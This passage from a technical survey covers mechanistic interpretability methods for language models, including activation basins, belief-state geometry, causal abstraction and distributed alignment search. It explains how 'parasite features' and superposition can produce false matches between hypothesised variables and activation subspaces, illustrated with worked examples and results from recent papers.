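In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied models with seven or eight billion parameters. They moved activations around circles and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part of the circle. Activations from real text lay in areas of low stretch, or basins, with a barrier of high stretch between one activation and another. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones mostly shared a basin. A network can therefore group arbitrary points in activation space differently from how it groups the activations that occur in use.

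They also tested whether the basins matter for the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text occupied three different basins. When they added a fixed vector, with its strength tuned, to the activations for English web text, the model chose a Chinese token 74.8 per cent of the time and a clearly non-Chinese one 8.2 per cent of the time. When they instead adjusted the strength for each activation to reach the lowest point of the neighbouring basin, the figures were 77.9 and 6.6 per cent. The best possible strength for each activation would have given 82.4 and 3.9 per cent. The basins help to predict the effect of an intervention, although a vector tuned without them does nearly as well.

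### Belief states and effects beyond the next token

Judging activations by the next token alone can merge states that differ in what they imply about later text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this in small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. An observer's belief state is the list η of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. A new token *x* changes it to

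η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their processes repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and the observer doesn't know where the sequence starts. After 01, the random bit must come next. After 10, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. So 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next after either sequence. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 per cent chance of being 0 in the second. The two sequences therefore belong in the same group if the outcome is the next token, but not if it is the next two tokens.

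Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers preserve such distinctions. One process they used emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. Using linear regression, they found a subspace of the activations that represents these belief states. Distances between the representations matched distances between the true belief states well (R² = 0.95) but distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31).

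They found this structure only when they combined the activations from all layers, and not in the last layer alone. This makes sense causally, because a last-layer activation affects only the prediction at its own position, while activations in earlier layers also affect predictions at later positions. The partition can therefore be coarser in the last layer than in earlier ones.

A regression shows only that the information is present in the activations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds interventions in transformers that process tokens from several coupled processes. Replacing the representation of one belief with a counterfactual representation steered that belief individually. This is evidence that the subspaces representing the beliefs are causes and can be set separately, at least to some extent.

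*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-9B is prompted with only a sequence from a hidden Markov model, linear regression can recover the belief states from its activations. A regression fitted to one version of a process worked well on similar versions but poorly on dissimilar ones, so a subspace found for one process may not work for another.

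Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for belief states in pretrained language models and notes that a triangle in activation space can be misleading. Mixtures of three hidden states form a triangle, but several latents that each cover a different range of one contextual variable can form one too, without representing a mixture of states. Belief states may also lie on curved surfaces. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds this for beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution. It reports that interventions along a straight line can unintentionally shift other quantities, and that interventions that follow the surface are better at avoiding this.

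### Discovering an abstraction without a hypothesis

All these studies begin with something the researcher has chosen, such as a pair of prompts, a concept or a known process. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the macro-variables and the causal graph between them from the neurons alone.

They assume that every causal arrow between neurons passes through one of a few latent factors. Each factor depends on some neurons and affects others. A graph is low-rank if it can be described with fewer factors than neurons. For example, if ten neurons affect ten others through one factor, the description needs 20 arrows instead of 100.

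Saulus and colleagues prove that, in a system with this structure, a model of the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the model of the neurons. However, overwriting a neuron replaces one input in the equation of every factor it feeds, which is not usually equivalent to setting a factor. To fix a factor's value, an experimenter generally has to control all the neurons that feed it, some of which may also feed other factors.

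Different sets of factors can also produce the same graph. The anchor assumption rules this out by requiring each factor to have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one affected only by that factor. Suppose neuron 1 feeds only factor 1, neuron 2 feeds only factor 2, and neuron 3 feeds both. If factor 1 affects neurons 5 and 6, and factor 2 affects neurons 6 and 7, the assumption holds.

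| Neuron | Neurons it affects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 |

The first two sets contain no smaller set from the table, so they belong to the anchors and show what each factor affects. The third set is the union of the first two. A researcher who knows the graph can therefore work out the factors without knowing beforehand which neurons are anchors.

This identifies the connections but not the scale on which to measure a factor. Without further assumptions, any invertible relabelling of a factor's values fits equally well. Assuming that the factors are linear functions of the neurons, for example, leaves only their scale and zero point undetermined.

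In simulated systems with known factors and at least some linear equations, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The researchers then trained five small networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. The learning algorithm received the activations from ordinary runs and from 48,000 runs in which the researchers had overwritten one neuron with a value it takes for some other input. They asked for up to three factors and compared these with concepts the networks might use.

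On a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1 and allows for non-linear relations, the factors scored 0.72 on average for the proposed concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. The scores for individual concepts are less impressive:

| Concept | Best score among the factors |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
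| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant) | 0.14 |

The method clearly found whether the number was even. The score for divisibility by 6 is harder to interpret, because evenness alone has a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 6. Divisibility by 3 was only weakly present, and the sum of the digits scored hardly higher than an irrelevant concept. Yet the networks were almost perfectly accurate, so they must have used something beyond evenness. Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned a different procedure from the one people would use. If so, a low score need not mean that the method failed.

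The networks also don't meet the method's assumptions exactly. Every neuron in one hidden layer feeds every neuron in the next, so the exact graph has just two factors, one for each step between layers, and these show only that each layer affects the next. A sparser graph with three factors can only be an approximation. Causal sufficiency also fails, because the input is a common cause of the neurons in the first hidden layer but isn't among the 96 variables.

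### DeepCFL and the scale of these methods

DeepCFL, a method that Swaroop, Elmoznino and Sridhar, in *Learning macro variables using Auto encoders*, propose, relies on simplicity instead of anchors. It requires a macro-variable to be simpler than its micro-variables, to share information with them, and to have a simple relation to other macro-variables. One autoencoder compresses the detailed cause into a summary *x*, and another compresses the detailed effect into a summary *y*. Training rewards both for reconstructing their data and penalises the error of a simple function *f* that predicts *y* from *x*:

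λ|*f*(*x*) − *y*|² / var(*y*)

Without the division by the variance of *y*, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking all values of *y* towards a constant.

Unlike causal feature learning, DeepCFL can produce continuous variables, but it doesn't require micro-states with the same summary to have the same effect. Its reconstruction term also rewards keeping details that make up much of the data, whether or not they affect anything. Swaroop and colleagues tested it on pairs of images of the same digit, where the correct macro-variable is the digit's identity, and not on a network's activations.

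None of these methods has partitioned a whole layer of a large language model. The largest simulated systems in which Saulus and colleagues tested their method had 128 variables, while Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per layer at each token position. The work on stable regions and basins is feasible for large models because it examines only selected lines and planes. Testing 50 points on one line takes 50 runs, but testing a grid with 50 points along each of the 896 axes of Qwen2-0.5B's activation would take about 10¹⁵²² runs. A partition of a whole layer therefore has to rest on assumptions about its structure, such as low rank. One way to test these assumptions is to intervene on the resulting factors and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. Saulus and colleagues leave this to future work.

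## Matching the variables of an algorithm to subspaces of activations

Researchers can avoid partitioning a whole layer if they already have a guess about how the network does a task. They write the guess as an algorithm with a few variables, then look for a part of the activation that behaves like one of those variables. The variables come from the researcher, and the experiment tests whether anything in the network corresponds to them.

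### Swapping the carry between two sums

To add 27 and 64 by hand, we add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 into the tens column. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and other researchers published in 2025, includes the hypothesis that a language model might do the same. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, examine this hypothesis, which we can write as a causal model:

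- Ones = sum of the ones digits
- Carry = 1 if Ones is above 9, and 0 otherwise
- Tens = sum of the tens digits + Carry
- Answer = 10 × Tens + last digit of Ones

For 27 + 64, Ones is 11, Carry is 1, Tens is 9 and the answer is 91. An interchange intervention runs the calculation for one input, the base, but gives a variable the value it would have on another input, the source. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, Carry changes from 1 to 0, so Tens becomes 8 and the answer becomes 81. This is the wrong sum, but it is what the algorithm predicts for the intervention.

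A researcher can do the same in a network by running it on both inputs, copying part of the activation from the source run into the base run, and then computing the later layers. If that part represents the carry, the model should output 81. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand which numbers in the activation represent "no carry", because the source run supplies them.

### Learning which subspace to swap

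The carry may not correspond to any particular neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In earlier work, Geiger and others had found no group of neurons that behaved like the variable "the first pair matches", but they did find such a variable after rotating the axes of a layer.

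Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for learning the rotation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes its basic operation as rotating the base and source activations, swapping a subspace, and rotating back. If the rows of a matrix R are *k* perpendicular directions of unit length, the altered activation is

**h**′ = **h**_base + Rᵀ(R**h**_source − R**h**_base)

For example, let R contain the single direction (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of two neurons. If the base activation is (2, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0), their values along this direction are 2 and 3. The swap adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (2.6, 1.8). The value along the direction is now 3, and the value along the perpendicular direction is still −1.

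The full procedure, which Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out formally, is as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm, and choose one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions *k*.
2. Pick a base and a source, and calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs, swap the subspace, and let the later layers compute an output.
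4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
5. After training on many pairs, count how often the network gives the algorithm's answer on new pairs. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A score of 100 per cent means the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for the swaps tested. Swaps use only values that some input produces, so they test less than setting the variable in every possible way would. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers don't agree on which version of causal abstraction suits which situation.

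Intermediate scores are common. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and searched each of its 12 layers for several possible variables, using subspaces of 256 dimensions. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, X + Y and Z fitted better than the other partial results, but neither fitted perfectly. The total scored 100 per cent in every layer, but this is weak evidence about the algorithm, because a subspace only has to contain whatever affects the answer to get that score.

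The researchers concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, so they let the algorithm vary with the input. This improves accuracy but weakens the hypothesis, because the combined algorithm can leave some inputs without any intermediate variable.

### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is a simple kind of alignment map. In principle, DAS could use any invertible function, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the result would then be uninformative. With no restriction on the map, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

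- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair one with each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

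Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a different activation. An unrestricted map can therefore use one coordinate for the proposed variable and the spare ones to record everything else about the input. A swap can create a combination of coordinates that no input produces, such as "27 + 64, but without a carry". The map can assign this combination to any unused activation that leads to the output 81. The map then works like a lookup table, and the network may not carry out any of the algorithm's steps.

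The researchers then tested whether such maps can be learned. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver was named first or second. Using a non-linear map, the researchers reached 100 per cent accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. These untrained models could not do the task, so they contained no algorithm for it. They also do not meet the theorem's last assumption, so this experimental result does not follow from the proof.

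Some matches failed. In small networks that compared pairs of objects, a variable that copied the first object scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small to extract this variable.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network represents non-linearly, while those who allow more flexible maps may find variables that aren't there. The paper offers no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps scored higher as the model improved during training, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. This seems to favour linear maps, but the researchers say they cannot formalise that intuition.

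### The subspace illusion

Rotations can produce false matches too. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion", which can occur, for example, in a layer of two neurons. The first neuron is 1 for inputs with some property and −1 for the rest, but has no effect on later layers. The second affects the output but is 0 on all ordinary inputs. If the base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0), swapping in the source's component along the direction halfway between the two axes changes the base to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron and changes the output, even though the information came from the first neuron, which has no effect on the output.

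Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a swap can use directions that don't affect later layers without being misleading. Suppose that earlier layers write a feature into both neurons, so that ordinary activations are either (−1, −1) or (1, 1), but later layers still read only the second neuron. The feature varies along the same halfway direction as before, but swapping the component along that direction now has the same result as changing the input. So to tell whether we have found an illusion, we need to know both the direction and which activations occur in ordinary use.

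*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the more general problem of interventions that activate directions the network doesn't normally use. These divergent representations are harmless if they differ from ordinary activations only in ways that later layers ignore, but they are a problem if they trigger behaviour through hidden pathways, as in the illusion.

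### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, shows that an alignment map can produce a false match by joining two directions that the network processes independently. The first is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. The second is a steering direction, along which moving an activation changes the output in a predictable way. The researchers call the combination a parasite feature. It doesn't require a neuron that later layers ignore or one that is normally inactive.

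One of their tests uses an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). A language model that has learned English does not follow this rule. But suppose an activation has one coordinate for the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another for the verb's number, negative for singular and positive for plural. In two sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, both subjects are singular, so the number coordinate is −1 in each. Now let the map replace these coordinates with *a* = gender and *b* = number − gender, and swap only *a* between the sentences.

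| Activation | *a* | *b* | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | singular |
| "Woman" | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | singular |
| "Man" with *a* from "woman" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | plural |
| "Woman" with *a* from "man" | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | singular |

Both swaps produce the verb that the absurd rule predicts. Changing *a* by 2 also changes the number coordinate by 2, because the map holds *b* fixed.

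The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can do this. Let the two groups of inputs be at least 2δ apart along the discriminative direction, and let members of the same group differ by at most σ. The map converts each difference into a push along the steering direction that is *m* times as large. A swap between groups must push any ordinary activation past the threshold *t* at which the output changes. If M is the largest value, positive or negative, that ordinary activations have along the steering direction, this requires 2δ*m* > M + *t*. A swap within a group must not change the output. If *g* is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and a threshold, this requires σ*m* < *g*. A suitable *m* exists whenever

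*g*/σ > (M + *t*)/2δ

The inequality holds if the two groups are compact and far apart, whether or not the discriminative direction affects the output in ordinary use. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

Researchers trained maps that rotate the activation and then apply a linear transformation to two coordinates, and they swapped one of those coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. No one would seriously propose that rule, and the model's ordinary sentences contradict it. The carry in addition is more worrying, because Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, so its answers almost always match those of the carrying algorithm. MIB's tests with rotations had failed to find a carry variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible map appeared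 to find one.

Further tests suggest that this carry variable is a parasite feature:

- The researchers moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional subspace. Sums with and without a carry lay on opposite sides along one diagonal, while the answer changed by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the corresponding directions lined up.
- Removing the whole subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent on average.
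- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent. A carry has no reason to add 3 to a sum.

The last test seems the most informative, because the method also succeeds easily for 1 to 9, and those results cannot reflect how the model adds. Its success with 10 is therefore weak evidence of a carry.

### Why these variables are gerrymandered

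Like total cholesterol, a parasite feature can have the same value in states with different effects. These states have little in common except that the map assigns them the same value. In the table, *a* is 1 for both the ordinary "woman" sentence and the altered "man" sentence, but the verb is singular in one and plural in the other. Setting *a* to 1 therefore has no definite effect on the verb. The subspace illusion has the same defect. Its variable is proportional to the sum of the two neurons, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only the second state changes the output.

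The grammar example also resembles the redescription of the shed, where setting one variable while holding a difference fixed meant changing two temperatures. The gender coordinate is a reasonable variable by itself, but the other coordinate, number − gender, is contrived. Holding it fixed while changing gender also changes number. A researcher who looked only at the swapped coordinate would miss this problem, because that coordinate tracks gender perfectly.

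However, calling the result a parasite feature assumes that gender and verb number operate independently in the network. *Parasite Features* uses an informal notion of independence and gives two conditions, either of which should usually be enough for it. Either the properties are causally unrelated in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output. The first condition is uncontroversial for gender and verb number, but not for the carry, because carrying does add 10 to a sum. The case for the carry therefore depends on the further tests.

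### Tests for a false match

Restricting the map to rotations makes false matches harder to produce. A rotation reads the difference between two activations along the same direction in which it writes the change, whereas an unrestricted linear map can read gender and write verb number. But the illusion and the theorem for rotations show that false matches can still occur. The restriction also makes failures hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searches for the carry in four-digit sums with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. In two versions of a language model, the best swaps gave the predicted answer on only 1.6 and 12.5 per cent of new problems. Scores were about as low on the problems used to choose the swaps, 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, so the search never found a working subspace. The models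 may lack a carry variable, or may represent it in a form that rotations cannot isolate.

A successful swap shows that a subspace is sufficient to control the output. Removing the subspace tests whether it is also necessary. If all ones digits are equally common, 45 per cent of two-digit sums involve a carry, so a model that treated every sum as if it had none would get 45 per cent wrong. The fall in Llama was only 0.3 percentage points, but this does not rule out a real carry variable, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component, for example with a backup elsewhere. The test cannot be used for the absurd grammatical rule, since the model never follows it.

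Testing on new inputs can detect maps that act as lookup tables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the flexible maps scored poorly when the test sentences contained none of the names used in training. But parasite features can pass this test, because they depend on directions that work for a whole class of inputs. *Parasite Features* gives another example, in which a map linked the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to whether Llama called the review positive or negative. The test reviews used nouns and adjectives that did not appear in training, yet swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

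We could also reject swaps that produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. This would catch the subspace illusion, but it may miss a parasite feature that uses a steering direction active in ordinary text, because the altered activation can then be one the network normally computes for other inputs.

A more specific test repeats the whole procedure after removing the identity of the variable. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used it to study whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. With this sentence added, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then found directions in the models' activations that represented which option the expert had chosen, and changed the activations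 along them to see whether the explanation changed.

In Llama 3.2 3B, this had a larger effect than changing the activation along a random direction with similar geometry, which is a common control. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction in the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer indicated which option the expert had named. This direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure rather than the variable, which the comparison with a random direction would not have shown.

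Such a control also has to make changes of similar size. Two directions of equal length can produce changes of very different sizes, because an activation may extend much further along one than the other. In a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, the effect on one measure was specific to the correct labels, but the sizes of the changes differed. The experiment also varied two things at once, namely which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim.

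A corresponding control for the carry would be to train the same kind of map on sums with scrambled carry labels. A similar control keeps the labels but changes the carry's effect, so that it adds 3 instead of 10. In both cases, a high score for the real variable is informative only if the control scores much lower.

### The defence of causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to carry out a computation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network into new variables and group these into the algorithm's variables, so that interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. This definition is relative to a class of permitted translations. The theorem about unrestricted maps therefore shows that the choice of class matters a great deal, but it doesn't refute the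 account.

They argue that we should settle such questions by looking at generalisation and prediction. When they wrote, linear maps had some support on these grounds. Researchers had found many variables with them and knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks did. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that language models also have representations too complex for linear maps, which makes it harder to justify always restricting the map to a rotation.

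Geiger and colleagues also connect implementation to representation. Part of a system represents a property only if it contains information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The suspected carry variable in Llama meets the first condition, because its discriminative direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one. It appears to fail the second, because the model adds almost as well without the subspace.

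One reason not to demand a perfect score is that a network can misrepresent its inputs. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly, except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network exactly, but a simpler algorithm without it lets us say that the network made a mistake. The simpler algorithm may also predict better how the network will treat new objects. Which one we choose depends partly on what we want to explain, much as which maps we permit depends on which variables we regard as natural.

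Requiring generalisation only to new inputs excludes lookup tables but not parasite features. The defence is stronger if the predictions must also hold under other interventions, such as removing the subspace. By that standard, the two-dimensional subspace in Llama is a poor candidate for the carry. The model might still carry the one using a variable that it represents elsewhere or non-linearly.

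## Whether feature values can be set independently when directions overlap

A parasite feature changes a second coordinate because a learned map connects the two. Superposition can cause a similar problem without such a map, because the features' directions overlap. Features stored in superposition may therefore fail the criterion that variables can be set independently.

### Three directions in a plane

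The smallest case is a layer of two neurons that stores three features. Their directions have unit length and are 120 degrees apart:

**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If the features have values z₁, z₂ and z₃, the activation is z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + z₃**d**₃. Suppose later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. The reading of the first feature is then

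r₁ = z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.5z₃

and the other two follow the same pattern. Adding 1 to z₁ raises r₁ by 1 and lowers r₂ and r₃ by 0.5 each.

No other change to the activation would avoid this. The three directions add up to zero, so the three readings do too, and setting two of them determines the third. If the layer stored only the first two features, their directions would still overlap, but their readings could be set independently. For example, moving the activation by (1, 0.58) would raise r₁ by 1 and leave r₂ unchanged. With more features than dimensions, there is generally no way to change one reading and leave all the others unchanged.

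A threshold can hide the disturbance. The last column shows the readings after the next step replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Feature values | Linear readings | Readings after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0.4, 0 | −0.2, 0.4, −0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

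Turning on the first feature works perfectly when the others are off. If the second feature is on at 0.4, turning on the first erases the second. Turning on all three gives the same activation as leaving all three off.

Random directions overlap less in larger layers. In 4,096 dimensions, their dot products are typically about 0.016, so twenty active features with a value of 1 would disturb another feature's reading by about 0.07, which a threshold of 0.5 easily removes. A thousand active features would disturb it by about 0.49, and the threshold would often fail to remove the disturbance.

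Whether an overlap matters therefore depends on which features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures interference between two features as the product of three quantities: the dot product of their directions, how often both are active, and the average product of their values when they are. Suppose this average is 4 for each of two pairs of features. If the first pair has a dot product of −0.5 and is active together once in a thousand activations, its interference is −0.002. If the second has a dot product of only 0.05 but is active together once in ten, its interference is 0.02, ten times as large in magnitude.

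This measure describes interference in ordinary use. An experimenter who switches on a feature in arbitrary texts can combine features that never normally occur together, causing interference that the measure counts as zero.

### What it means to set a feature

We can always set a feature in the sense of replacing z₁ with another number and adding the difference, multiplied by **d**₁, to the activation. This arithmetic works for every latent in every dictionary, so we learn nothing about the network from being able to do it. In a stricter sense, setting a feature also requires that the readings of the other features not change. We can also require that the network could produce the resulting activation from some input.

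A feature can meet either of these stricter requirements and fail the other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example in which ordinary activations fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is unchanged, but the new activation is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that such swaps eventually leave the region of ordinary activations unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. It also found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced activations outside the usual distribution.

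The three directions in a plane show the reverse. Turning on the first feature when the second is at 1 halves the second's reading. But if some text contains both features, the network produces exactly this activation on that text.

With a sparse autoencoder, we can check the other readings by passing the altered activation through the encoder again. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) moved activations in the directions of latents, re-encoded them, and found that some previously active latents were no longer detected. It concludes that this interference doesn't fully explain why latents disappear when a real prompt becomes more specific.

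### Weekdays on a circle

Some features need more than one dimension. In several language models, the average activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees and the days are evenly spaced, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). Setting the first coordinate to −0.90 therefore doesn't determine the day. If we start from Monday and change only that coordinate, we get (−0.90, 0), halfway between Thursday and Friday.

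The two coordinates can't be set separately because their squares must add up to 1 at every point on this circle. The weekday can still be a good causal variable, but the variable is the angle, and an intervention has to change both coordinates together.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested such interventions in Llama 3.1 8B with questions like "What is four days after Monday?" They fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven answers, then moved an activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line. When the activation followed the curve, the model's answer passed through the intervening days in order. When it followed the straight line, which cuts across the circle, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and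 in some tasks unrelated words briefly became more probable than any answer of the right type.

The angle may not be continuous, however. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle in layer 2 of the same model. The effect on later layers was small near each day and large between days, so the output changed in steps. They also looked for inputs that would put an activation between two days:

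- Giving a time of day shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Adding "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount.
- In 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with almost nothing between them.

In layer 2, the variable therefore seems to have seven values. An experimenter can set the angle to a point between Monday and Tuesday, but the network doesn't appear to use that value. The response was smoother when Gupta and colleagues intervened in layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked. Activations there mostly represent the answer the network is about to give, which can be split between two days.

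### Adding months in base 10

Finding a circle in a network's activations doesn't show that the network calculates with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the circle of months six places.

They established this by swapping subspaces between prompts. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Swaps like this gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a question about months into a sum made the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time.

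The model stores the sum on several circles at once, including ones with periods 2, 5 and 10. The number 14 is at 144 degrees on the period-10 circle, 288 degrees on the period-5 circle and 0 degrees on the period-2 circle, which records whether the number is even. To change the sum, Feucht and colleagues moved each circle's sine and cosine together to the angle for the new number. They had to use ten times the usual radius, so successful steering probably required activations the network would not produce by itself.

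The neurons that write to circles of different periods do so in perpendicular directions, so changing the position on one circle need not disturb the others. But the positions still constrain each other. For example, a number that ends in 4 has to be even. Of the 100 ways to combine positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, only ten correspond to a whole number. The three circles are therefore parts of one variable, the sum, rather than independent variables, even though their directions don't overlap.

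### Changing one attribute of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether interpretability methods can change one attribute without changing others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a method has found a candidate feature for a city's continent. The experimenter copies the feature's value from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should then answer "Asia" when asked for Paris's continent, but still answer "French" when asked what people there speak.

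The first kind of success gives a cause score and the second an isolation score, and the final score is their average. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, taking each method's best layer:

| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS, trained to change the attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained to preserve the others | 60.1 | 65.6 |

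These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would average about 50, with an isolation score near 100 and a cause score near 0. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below that, perhaps partly because Huang and colleagues replaced the activation with an imperfect reconstruction.

Every supervised method had trouble separating two pairs of attributes, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the network. One pair was country and language, which are related in the real world, so a model that has learned geography might reasonably change its answer about one when the other changes. The other pair was latitude and longitude. A city at a given latitude can have almost any longitude, so failure to separate these is better evidence that the network's representations are entangled.

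### Steering one concept among four

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used generated sentences that vary in four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By correlational measures, the latents looked well separated. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten latents.

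They then took the latent that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as past tense, and set it to five times its highest normal value. Classifiers on the final layer measured how much every concept changed. To measure selectivity, they divided a latent's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the others. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and types of autoencoder. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so a score of 0.25 means the average side effect was about half as large as the intended effect.

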